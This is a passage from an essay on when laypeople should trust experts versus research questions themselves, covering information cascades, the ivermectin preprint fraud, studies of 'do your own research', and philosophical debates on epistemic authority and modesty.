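A cascade begins as soon as one side is two doctors ahead. The first two doctors are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two start afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and adding more doctors doesn't reduce it. If 101 doctors voted on their own evidence without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

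A single good check can break a cascade. Suppose someone whose investigations are right 90% of the time announces that the drug doesn't work. The probability that it works falls from about 84% (odds of 49 to 9) to about 38%. The next doctor will then go by their own evidence again, and the group can start to learn. But the investigator has to explain how they reached their answer, or the others may mistake it for one more opinion.

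Real cascades can be harder to break than the one in the model, where everyone knows that Carla and Dev were following the others. An outsider who sees fifty real doctors prescribing a drug may assume they made fifty separate judgments. But real doctors can also talk to one another. If Carla had prescribed the drug but published her doubts, Dev could have combined her evidence with his own. People can follow the group in what they do and still help correct it, provided they report what they found.

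Gao and Xiao saw something similar when they gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and asked them to test six hypotheses. Written criticism from other agents left the spread of answers almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. A reader who saw only the final answers would have found much more agreement than in the first answers, even though the agents had no new data.

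Michael Plant's worry that effective altruists defer too much fits this model. He added that people may be afraid to criticise those with more power. These were his impressions, without measurements, and the movement does reward some criticism. GiveWell, for example, has run a contest for people who could change its mind. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested that a local group could spend a day investigating one claim together, which would also share out the work.

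A third commenter proposed weighing the costs and benefits before publishing the results of an investigation. If questions about bednets might put off donors, the commenter argued, the movement should share them only if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. This would be a bad policy for a group that wants to correct itself. Readers who knew about it would have to wonder with each favourable report whether someone had held back an unfavourable one, so they would learn less from all the reports, including the honest ones.

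### Students who looked at the data

In November 2020, six researchers at two Egyptian universities posted a paper online reporting that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19 in a study of 600 patients. No journal had reviewed the paper, but about 30 other studies cited it. South Africa's health department warned in January 2021 that the paper left out important details, yet it stayed in circulation for another six months.

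Jack Lawrence, a student in London, read the ivermectin paper for a class, according to The Rheumatologist. Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* reports that most of the introduction seemed to have come from other people's writing, and that the file the researchers posted as their original data didn't match the paper. In one group of 100 patients, the paper reported four deaths and the file contained none. Nick Brown, a specialist in scientific fraud, found blocks of data copied from one patient to another, including the misspelling "coguh". About 80 patients appeared more than once.

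Research Square, which hosted the paper, withdrew it in July 2021, a day after Grftr News got in touch. The paper's authors hadn't replied to the site's questions when it published the story.

Reviews that combined the results of many trials had already included the withdrawn study. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that one influential review had counted it as two separate trials. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021) reported the planned retraction of another review, with a new version to be submitted without the study. When the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz recalculated two such reviews without the study, much of the apparent benefit disappeared. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a later review of 40 randomised trials, found no statistically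 significant effect on deaths.

Comparing the deaths in the paper with the deaths in the file didn't require understanding how ivermectin works, so outsiders can do this kind of checking well. Thomas Herndon, who found the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, was also a student working from the original file.

People inside a field may notice more than outsiders but find it harder to speak up. Graduate students exposed the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had invented data for years. According to Scientific American, which draws on a 2013 article by the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee, one student noticed anomalies in 2010 in three experiments that Stapel had supposedly run for him, and asked for the raw data. Stapel said he no longer had them. The student told a young professor, who proposed a joint study to get a closer look and also found inconsistencies. A senior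 colleague told the professor he had no obligation to report them.

The student and another graduate student carried on. She went through several of Stapel's datasets and found one with two nearly identical rows. The head of department was Stapel's friend, so they waited to tell him until they were all at a conference in London, where he couldn't go straight to Stapel. The first student and the professor later asked Bhattacharjee not to name them because they feared for their careers. Lawrence didn't depend on the ivermectin researchers for a degree or a job, which must have made it easier for him to go public.

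These stories make outsiders look better than they probably are. A student who exposes a fraud becomes famous, while one who makes a baseless accusation is usually forgotten, so the famous cases don't show how often outsiders are wrong. A false accusation can also do lasting harm to an honest researcher. Lawrence's site reduced that risk by showing the data to Brown and other specialists and putting its findings to the authors before publishing anything.

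## Do people who research a question themselves reach truer beliefs?

Jack Lawrence and Thomas Herndon both found serious errors by looking at data themselves, but their successes don't tell us what usually happens when people do this. *Lay research* is a layperson's attempt to settle an expert question from first-order evidence. Its critics argue that it usually leaves people with worse beliefs than trusting the experts would, and some experiments seem to support them.

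### "Do your own research"

"Do your own research" (DYOR) is a popular slogan for lay research. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, traced it to Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist of the 1990s, though they aren't sure he invented it. Cooper told people to "read everything, believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". He believed that a secret plot to set up a world government would let aliens enslave humanity, and that John F. Kennedy's driver had shot the president with an alien-made weapon.

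Other fringe figures discouraged their followers from checking. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed in a 1950 bestseller that planets had nearly collided with Earth in ancient times. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Velikovsky wanted his readers to leave the research to him.

People use the slogan "do your own research" to recommend a way of forming beliefs, but also to win arguments. Someone who has no evidence to offer can say it and leave the other person to look for some. Others can mention that "some say" vaccines cause cancer and invite listeners to look into it, which spreads the claim without quite asserting it. Supporters of the slogan say they value independence, evidence and an open mind, so advice to leave research to the experts can sound to them like an attack on those values.

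People don't always use the slogan "do your own research" against experts. Chinn, Hasell and Shao (2024), in *What does it mean to "do your own research?"*, studied Facebook and Instagram posts about reproductive health, food and vaccines, and found people using the slogan to promote everything from treatments that experts recommend to conspiracy theories. *Trusted Sources of COVID-19 Vaccine Information among Hesitant Adopters* quotes an American who used Google to find trustworthy news about the vaccines and decide which one to get.

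### What does competent research require?

Ballantyne and colleagues think that whether people can research a question competently depends on the question. They give two conditions that any competent inquiry must meet:

1. The person's way of finding and judging evidence would give them the right answer often enough.
2. The person isn't in a position to recognise that the inquiry is irresponsible.

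In their example, someone looks at a window to find out whether it is raining, but a neighbour's faulty sprinkler sometimes wets the glass. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the sprinkler runs at random for two hours a day. The window is wet from rain 10% of the time and from the sprinkler alone about 7.5%, so a wet window means rain only 57% of the time (10 ÷ 17.5). If the sprinkler instead runs for ten seconds a week, a wet window almost always means rain.

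If the sprinkler runs often, a person who has never heard of it is using a method that fails the first condition, though they aren't being irresponsible. Someone who knows about the sprinkler and trusts the window anyway fails the second, even if it happens to be raining. The first condition depends on facts outside the researcher's head, so a careful person can do badly on the internet because other people have filled the search results with rubbish.

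Ballantyne and colleagues doubt that most people meet these conditions on difficult questions. People often stop gathering evidence too early. If one coin lands heads five times out of five, and another three times out of five, most people feel ready to judge the first coin but not the second. A fair coin lands the same way five times in a row about 6% of the time, so neither sample is large enough. People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and judge it less strictly. Ballantyne and colleagues think that overcoming these habits takes teaching and other social support, as well as effort.

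### Levy's case for deferring

Levy goes further and argues that lay research on expert questions is usually a bad way to find out the truth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Expertise is very narrow, so on almost any difficult question, almost everyone is a layperson.
2. On disputed questions, there is plenty of misleading evidence that looks convincing to a layperson.
3. So laypeople who try to settle these questions themselves will often end up with false beliefs.
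4. Even those who end up with true beliefs may not be justified in holding them.
5. Deferring to the experts is usually more reliable, and at worst about as unreliable.
6. So a layperson who wants the truth should defer.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose someone correctly believes that the plane impacts and the fires brought down the Twin Towers. They read several conspiracy websites and find ten objections about how steel behaves, but can answer only three. Even if they keep their belief, it now seems less justified, because they know of seven objections they can't answer. Their method could also easily have led them to the opposite conclusion.

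Levy thinks it is unfair to blame conspiracy theories on people who believe whatever they read, because many contrarians work hard at their research. Active members of Reddit's conspiracy forum spend a lot of time discussing which sources count as evidence. Some online groups opposed to COVID-19 restrictions held tutorials on analysing the raw figures, and banned links to other people's interpretations. Levy concludes that this research helped lead contrarians to their views.

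Research may have misled the people in these examples, but the examples leave out people whose research went well. Someone who investigates the moon landings and concludes that they happened has little reason to join a conspiracy forum. To know how often research misleads people, we would need to follow everyone who started, not just those who ended up disagreeing with the experts.

The fifth step is also bold. Levy originally wrote that deferring to a consensus was reliable, but he weakened this to a comparison after a reviewer reminded him how many published findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. He also discusses tasks that experts do poorly, such as economic and political prediction, where Philip Tetlock found them no more reliable than other people. Levy replies that laypeople can learn to give such predictions little weight, and that they would probably do no better by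 relying on themselves.

Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compares three ways of dealing with a controversial question: accept what the experts say, evaluate the arguments yourself, or have no opinion. Huemer argues that the second, which teachers of critical thinking recommend, is usually worse than both of the others for gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

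Thinking for yourself can be worse than having no opinion, depending on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose the experts are right about eight out of ten controversies, and a layperson who judges the arguments alone is right about six. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, deferring to the experts scores 8 − 2 = 6, thinking for yourself scores 6 − 4 = 2, and having no opinion scores 0. If a false belief is twice as bad, the scores are 4, −2 and 0.

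The result depends on how accurate laypeople and experts are, which can't be worked out from the argument itself. A layperson who was right nine times out of ten would be more accurate than these experts. The argument also requires an expert view to accept, and experts disagree on many controversial questions.

### Shallow and deep research

Levy recommends *shallow research*, which means consulting sources written for non-experts that you have good reason to think reliable. For example, someone who comes across David Irving's denial of the Holocaust might read the Wikipedia article about him and a book by the historian Richard Evans. This reader is mainly trying to find out whom to trust, and assumes that Evans gets most of the facts right.

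*Deep research* means engaging with the first-order evidence. In Irving's case, it might mean searching the German federal archives. GiveWell's work on bednets was deep research, as is nearly every minimal-trust investigation, so Levy's warning applies directly to Karnofsky's method.

But some checks of first-order evidence take little expertise, such as looking for a quotation in its source or comparing the ivermectin paper with its data file, where Lawrence found a mismatch. Levy's argument is about questions that need expertise, so he can accept these checks. His warning is more relevant to the next step, deciding what an error means for the larger question. A wrong death count shows that one study is unreliable, but not whether the drug works.

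### Researching in order to understand

Jonathan Matheson also thinks that deferring to experts is the better way to get true beliefs, but according to Levy, he recommends doing your own research to understand what the experts tell you. A person can know from the experts that carbon dioxide is warming the planet without being able to say what would happen if power stations switched from coal to gas. Someone who understands the subject can answer questions like that. Many philosophers think you can't gain this understanding just by being told things, although some disagree.

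People can understand a subject well and still hold false beliefs about it. Dan Kahan found that people on the political right who don't consider climate change a significant problem tend to know more about how it works than people who do. Levy imagines someone who believes the US government was complicit in the attacks of 11 September 2001. After years of research, this person might be able to explain the official account better than most people who accept it.

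Levy agrees with Matheson that understanding is valuable, but thinks Matheson overlooks a risk. Someone who reads about vaccines just to understand them will come across claims that seem to contradict the experts, and may start to believe them. Levy therefore recommends *exploratory inquiry*, in which you examine the evidence while expecting the experts to be right. He compares it to looking through a book of optical illusions, where you expect the pictures to mislead you.

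His main example is a school experiment on Hooke's law, which says that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it. Students often get results that don't fit the law. They and their teachers assume that someone made a mistake, and they are nearly always right.

Bayes' rule shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a student gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that Hooke's law is true. A class experiment would seem to contradict the law 90% of the time if it were false, but also 30% of the time if it were true, because students make measurement errors. A contradictory result divides the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which still leaves them above 3,000 to 1, so the student learns less about the law than about how hard it is to measure a spring.

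Levy calls this attitude dogmatic, but he doesn't think the experts' view should have infinite weight. If enough different attempts to confirm their view fail, a layperson can reasonably start to worry, and should then consult other people, especially those with more expertise. He admits there is no formula for how much weight to give the experts, so people can easily give their own findings too much weight without noticing.

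The advice also depends on starting with the right experts. A patient who trusts a quack could follow it perfectly by learning the quack's theory well and dismissing every good study that contradicts it as misleading.

UNC's *Playing the expert* (2023) argues that people who think they are doing their own research are often engaged in "epistemic cosplay", repeating the arguments of experts they have chosen as if the expertise were their own. This is easy to do by accident. One way to catch it is to ask yourself a question your sources didn't discuss, such as how many lives bednets would save in a country with half as much malaria. If you have memorised the arguments without understanding them, you will struggle to answer.

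Karnofsky investigates to find out what is true, so he isn't following Levy's advice. But he could treat almost all the same work as exploratory, and it would still remind him how hard understanding is. His approach would differ at the end, when he decided what to believe.

### When outsiders help the experts

Levy concedes that lay research has other benefits. AIDS activists learned the language of virology because researchers wouldn't otherwise listen to them. They became competent in the science and helped make the research more inclusive of everyone with the disease. Indigenous people may know things about managing land or the medicinal value of plants that officially recognised experts have missed. Laypeople also occasionally uncover a real conspiracy, partly because experts may depend on the conspirators for information or fear for their own reputations.

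Outsiders can help a field even when they are wrong. Levy thinks ill-motivated attacks by non-experts probably improved evolutionary theory and climate science, because they exposed gaps that scientists then filled. In such cases the benefit goes to the group, while the outsider may keep believing a bad argument against evolution even after it prompts a biologist to do better work.

The AIDS activists are a better model for an investigator, but they succeeded by acquiring some expertise, so they don't show that laypeople can do without it.

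### Confidence after a little practice

Lay research would be much safer if beginners knew how little they knew. Six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) tested whether they do. In four of them, people learned a task such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The symptoms were useful but imperfect clues, so even a skilled participant would sometimes be wrong.

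The participants weren't overconfident at first. After a few diagnoses, their confidence rose far above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". They traced it to theories people formed after seeing only a few cases. Someone whose first three feverish patients all had the disease might decide that fever was the deciding symptom, even though the pattern was partly luck. As later cases challenged these theories, confidence stopped rising for a while.

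In the other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same pattern in people's knowledge of money. Self-ratings of financial literacy rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones, and rose again in late adulthood, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily with age. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people of different ages also differ in other ways, including when they grew up.

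The Learning Scientists' *“Blips” of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* describes a similar effect in people who read only headlines. They felt they understood the news better when they actually understood it less.

Ballantyne and colleagues recommend asking yourself "Am I competent enough to do this?" before you start. The advice is sensible, but overconfidence makes it harder to follow, because people in a beginner's bubble are likely to say yes.

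### Looking up the news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested research by ordinary people more directly. In five experiments, they asked Americans to judge popular news articles, many of them within two or three days of publication. They asked some participants to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the articles separately, and the researchers used their most common verdict as the correct answer.

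In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, several months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
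| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Two separate groups, with their searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, belief in false articles rose from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false called it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true switched to calling it false.

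The fifth experiment suggests why. Aslett and colleagues recorded the first ten Google results that people saw. Among people who searched about false articles, 38% got at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about true ones. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

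One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" did. Reliable journalists don't use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returns pages by people who already believe the story. The searcher sees several websites that agree and may not realise that they are copying one another.

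People who saw only very reliable results were not measurably more or less likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues warn that this comparison can't establish cause, since people who get better search results may also differ in other ways.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so its overall effect is harder to judge. If a new false belief does as much harm as a new true belief does good, the first experiment's results imply that searching does more good than harm when fewer than 56% of the articles people look up are false (7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 5.7)). The second experiment's results put the limit at only 23%. Searching about everything might help, since most of the news people see online is true. But people probably search more often when something looks suspicious, and a larger share of those articles will be false.

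The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. In experiments 2 to 4, the same people gave a second opinion, and some might have changed their answer even without searching. The fact-checkers also often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues used only articles whose verdict would have stood even if one fact-checker had changed their vote, the effect pointed the same way, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

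The experiments also tested searching with very little guidance. Lessons in lateral reading, which teach people what to search for and how to judge the results, have usually helped more. The data come from 2019 to 2021, before many people could ask a chatbot instead. Sanderson, in *People trust themselves more than they trust the news. They shouldn’t*, thinks search results have become worse since then, partly because of generative AI.

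### People who like the slogan

Chinn and Hasell (2023), in *Support for “doing your own research” is associated with COVID-19 misperceptions*, studied people's attitudes instead. They surveyed Americans in December 2020 (using answers from 1,421 people) and again in March 2021 (975 people). They measured support for the slogan by asking how far people agreed with three statements, such as "Anyone can be an expert on something if they do enough research."

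Chinn and Hasell found that each extra point of support, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.12 points less accuracy on a five-point scale of beliefs about COVID-19. It also went with 0.24 points less trust in scientific institutions on a seven-point scale. Both results adjust for age, education, political party, news use and other factors. Someone who strongly agreed with the three statements would therefore score about 0.7 points lower on accuracy than a similar person who strongly disagreed, a large gap of almost one standard deviation.

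Barncard (2023) reports in *During pandemic, proponents of 'doing your own research' believed more COVID misinformation* that supporters of the slogan also became less trusting and less accurate between the two surveys. Chinn told The Badger Herald that supporters' trust fell a little over time, even after she and Hasell accounted for their earlier levels of trust. This doesn't show that research caused the changes, because people who are losing trust in scientists for other reasons may be drawn to the slogan.

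Some of the link with trust comes from how the questions are worded. In the published survey, two of the three statements about research compare it with relying on "experts and intellectuals", so people who distrust scientists will tend to agree with them. Two of the nine COVID-19 items are also debatable. The survey counted it as a mistake to believe that the current strain of the virus was made in a laboratory, or that hospitals and doctors were profiting from the pandemic. Most of the other items are much clearer, such as whether huge doses of vitamin C can cure COVID-19.

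More importantly, the three statements don't measure whether people had researched anything. Chinn later said that support for the slogan "is really not associated with much information seeking", and that it looks more like a way of expressing an anti-establishment view. She also pointed to evidence that patients who look for more information about their health conditions have better treatment outcomes. So we can learn something from the survey about people who like the slogan, but very little about how doing research affects people.

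This seems to conflict with Levy's description of contrarians as hard-working. Both could be right, because the people who write tutorials for an online group may be a small, unusually diligent minority of those who agree with the slogan.

### Would a hundred hours be different?

Karnofsky's investigations are very different from a quick search about a news story. An investigator who reads the original studies depends much less on the first ten Google results and has time to discover that several websites share one source. The zombie experiments also suggest that a longer investigation might get past the worst of the early overconfidence. Participants were more confident than accurate after a few cases, but their confidence stopped rising as later cases exposed bad theories.

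However, extra time helps only if investigators can learn when they are wrong. Someone who spends a hundred hours reading about diet may never find out whether their conclusion was correct. Ballantyne and colleagues give the example of amateur mathematicians who try to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible, but amateurs have still spent decades on their own solutions and tried to persuade professionals that the proof is mistaken.

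The successful outsiders had more contact with people who could correct them. GiveWell checked its deworming findings with the scholars behind the estimate, and Lawrence showed the ivermectin data to specialists. These cases suggest that expert feedback may matter more than the hours spent researching, but a few successes can't establish that.

Karnofsky's own record doesn't settle the question either. He reports that about half of his investigations end in agreement with the experts or conventional wisdom, but not how often he turned out to be right in the other half. Without that figure, we can't tell whether Levy's warning applies to him and he would have done better to defer.

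None of these experiments had people investigate one question for anything like a hundred hours. They also didn't test whether a deep investigation helps people choose better sources on other questions, which is the main benefit Karnofsky claims.

Researchers could test both by taking published findings that other teams were about to repeat and randomly dividing volunteers into two groups. Each volunteer in one group would spend a hundred hours investigating a finding, while the other group would only read a summary of expert opinion. The repeat studies would later give some indication of who was right. Both groups could also judge sources on a subject they hadn't studied.

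Such a study would need many volunteers. Suppose one group would be right 80% of the time and the other 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need about this many people, each judging one finding:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.1² = 196

The investigators would spend 19,600 hours between them, or nearly ten years of full-time work.

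## What should you believe when your findings contradict the experts?

Suppose the experts in some field agree on a claim, and 95% of the claims they agree on in this way are right. A beginner investigates the claim and concludes that the experts are wrong. Beginners like this one reach a contrary result 70% of the time when the experts are wrong, but also 30% of the time when the experts are right, because they make mistakes. The odds that the experts are right start at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. After the beginner's result, they are:

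19 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 8.1

This is a probability of about 89%. The beginner has found some evidence against the experts but should still expect them to be right.

Now suppose a careful investigator gets the same result. This person notices real errors no more often than the beginner, but wrongly contradicts the experts only 2% of the time:

19 × 0.02 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.54

The probability that the experts are right falls to about 35%, so the careful investigator should think they are probably wrong.

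The two investigators might have written identical reports, but they differ in their false-alarm rate, the chance of contradicting experts who are right. Skill at spotting real errors matters much less. Even if the beginner caught every one, the experts would still be 85% likely to be right. With these numbers, a contrary result makes the experts more likely wrong than right only if the investigator's false-alarm rate is below about 3.7% (0.7 ÷ 19).

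### How often do you raise a false alarm?

Hardly anyone could show that their own rate is that low. To be reasonably sure of it, an investigator would have to examine about 80 claims the experts had right without raising a single false alarm. At 100 hours per claim, this would take four years of full-time work. The investigator would also need some way to find out afterwards that the experts had been right.

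Feeling sure of your findings is poor evidence that you are competent to judge them. Drawing on David Dunning's research, Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that people judge their own competence by cues such as how easily reasons come to mind, and that these cues mislead people who lack it. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) imagines learning that men like him tend to grade papers differently depending on the name at the top. He has never noticed himself doing this, but he wouldn't expect to, so he thinks he should still trust his grades less unless he grades anonymously.

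An investigator who isn't sure how careful they are should average the false-alarm rates they might have. If 2% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 16%, and the experts are still 81% likely to be right after a contrary result. That is much closer to the beginner's answer than to the careful investigator's.

How often someone disagrees with experts can help show whether those disagreements are justified. Suppose a person has investigated 20 expert claims and rejected 5. If the experts are right 95% of the time, only about 1 of the 20 claims should be wrong, so at least 4 of the 5 rejections are probably mistakes. Karnofsky says that half of his investigations end in agreement with experts or conventional wisdom. If the other half all contradicted a consensus that is right 95% of the time, this test would suggest that most of those disagreements were mistakes. But some of those investigations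 may have ended in uncertainty, and he may choose questions on which the usual view is weaker.

### Does an expert's word replace your reasons?

These calculations combine the investigator's result with the experts' word. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's word replaces your own reasons, so on her view the investigator's result would add nothing. According to Baril's review of the book, you should even be ready to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it.

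Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light even when in a hurry, without weighing the hurry against the law.

Raz's main argument is that if you make up your own mind first and then give some extra weight to the authority's view, you will still overrule the authority sometimes, and in those cases you will make more mistakes than the authority would have. Suppose an expert answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are unrelated to hers. You will disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. If you overrule her on 10 of the 34, chosen no better than at random, your accuracy will be about 84%, compared with 90% if you always agreed with her.

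In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey replies that you could follow the expert every time without discarding your own reasons, by always giving hers more weight. Your accuracy would be the same. Lackey also thinks it is better to follow the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. If you overruled the expert on two questions and were right both times, you would reach 92% accuracy. This is true, but people can't always tell whether they know something or only feel certain of it. The exceptions improve your accuracy only if you are right in more than half of them.

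Grundmann defends Zagzebski's side with a different argument. A good expert has usually considered the evidence a layperson has, and has judged it better. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice, and so moves away from the more reliable judgment. He says this holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that:

- they have relevant evidence the expert lacks
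- the expert's judgment relies on reasons from outside her field
- the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

The first condition matters a great deal for a minimal-trust investigation. When GiveWell traced the deworming estimate to a badly labelled table, it had evidence that the experts behind the report apparently hadn't considered, so even on Grundmann's view, their authority didn't replace it. But it is often hard to find out what an expert has considered. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, reports Jonathan Matheson's point that someone who has only accepted an expert's word can't tell whether the expert took a new objection into account.

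### When an expert says something absurd or monstrous

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because you are more sure that you shouldn't take that many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to your health. Lackey and Grundmann think this answer fails, because comparing how sure you are of each means giving weight to your own reasons, and once an authority has replaced those reasons, they should have no weight.

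Grundmann's solution is that an expert's judgment replaces only your reasons from within her field. You can still reject the pills because you would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. If a weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, you can object on grounds of physics. If a friend who is good at mental arithmetic says that each of five diners owes €450 on a bill of €242, you can point out that a share can't be bigger than the whole. Grundmann examines eight such cases and finds that in six, laypeople have enough independent reasons to reject the expert's judgment. In the other two, the pills and Lackey's pastor, the answer depends on whether the layperson can find out what other experts think.

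If the pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men, most people could reply that other moral authorities disagree. But if the community has no contact with outsiders, Grundmann accepts that its members should believe the pastor, and says that rational beliefs are sometimes false. On Lackey's view, a woman there can weigh the pastor's word against everything she knows about the women around her. This is a much better result, because Grundmann's view gives the least room for independent judgment to the isolated people who need it most. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds another objection, and Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of the replacing view against her.

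Adding your first impression to the evidence goes wrong more easily when a true claim sounds absurd. If you lengthened a rope tied tightly around the equator by 12 metres and spaced it evenly, it would sit about 1.9 metres above the ground (12 ÷ 2π), but most people guess almost nothing. Someone who gave a lot of weight to that first impression would reject a correct proof.

How much weight to give your impression that an expert's claim is absurd depends on how often experts' true claims also seem absurd. In modern physics they often do, so a layperson's disbelief is almost no evidence against a claim. But sensible prescriptions almost never involve thousands of pills an hour, so disbelief is excellent evidence against one that does. If a claim would seem absurd to you equally often whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and you should ignore your impression. Adding your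 own evidence to the experts' then gives the same answer as replacing your judgment with theirs. Adding is therefore the better general rule if people are honest about their error rates, but replacing is a safer habit for those who can't be.

The two rules also differ when an investigator agrees with the experts. If the beginner had agreed with them, adding would have raised the probability that they were right from 95% to about 98%, while replacing would have left it at 95%. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacing gives problematic results in such cases.

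### Epistemic modesty

People in the effective altruism movement debate similar questions under the name *epistemic modesty*. Gregory Lewis (2017) defends a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He thinks your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally reliable person. In practice, he recommends finding the relevant experts and believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

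Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all their evidence, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A third person who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and would settle on 60%. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right answer can't depend on which of them you are. When the other person is an expert, he compares your brain to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, because you learn practically nothing more from the sundial once you have read the clock.

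Lewis thinks they should also settle on 60% if they can't discuss the tree, but this doesn't always follow. If they started at even odds and then looked at separate evidence, multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3 gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. Averaging makes more sense when both have seen the same evidence and one of them has misjudged it.

Lewis is most convincing on objections that experts have already heard. A student in a first economics class learns that a minimum wage must reduce employment, because firms won't pay workers more than their work is worth. Yet Lewis cites a poll in which 38 leading American economists were fairly evenly divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. These economists know the student's argument, so they must also know something the student doesn't.

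Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017), the book starts from how often prestigious institutions have harmful incentives. Yudkowsky thinks a person can sometimes work out where experts are likely to fail. For example, he believed he could recognise a better monetary policy than the Bank of Japan's.

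One of Yudkowsky's objections to modesty is that it makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Suppose a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming. Someone who considered only this fact would put their own chance of dreaming at one in three. But a person who is awake has other evidence, such as how clear and orderly their experience is. In the same way, he says, someone who has practised avoiding a particular bias shouldn't assume they are only as reliable as the average person who thinks they reason well.

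That is a good objection to ignoring the details, but Lewis doesn't ask people to ignore them. He asks anyone who disagrees with the experts, "How are you better?" Having read all the original studies is a relevant answer if people who do that are right more often. Finding your own argument convincing isn't a relevant answer, because people who are wrong also find their arguments convincing.

Yudkowsky's other objection is stronger. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist has to explain why the majority doesn't count. If the atheist may defer only to scientists, then a believer may defer only to priests. Lewis himself puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts the majority because people don't form this belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are believers, because belief may have drawn them to the subject. These adjustments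 are sensible, but he admits that making them starts to look like judging the question for yourself. He also gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether vastly more powerful explosives are possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes, so that person would have needed some knowledge of physics to know whom to ask.

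In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduces Yudkowsky's position to two claims, that a reasonable outsider can do better than the experts on many questions and that outsiders can reliably tell which ones. The second is much harder to establish. Lewis thinks the best-known contrarians are right more often than chance, but still wrong more often than right. He credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI, and little else. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the same circle has a very strong record. Neither gave a count of successes and failures, so readers can't tell who is right. The Bank of Japan example doesn't help much either because, as Lewis points out, Yudkowsky got his argument from a recognised authority.

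Modesty also seems to require giving up modesty, because most philosophers reject strong versions of it. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule, though he calls the exception inelegant. Christensen argues that no exception is needed, because someone can rationally keep forming modest beliefs while doubting that modesty is the correct theory.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. If a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old each make a surprising statement about rocks, you should believe the geologist. But if both then give equally good technical arguments that you can follow, with references you can check, the geologist has hardly any advantage left.

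His explanation is that truth affects which arguments are available, and the arguments affect what experts believe. Once you know the argument, the expert's opinion has nothing to add:

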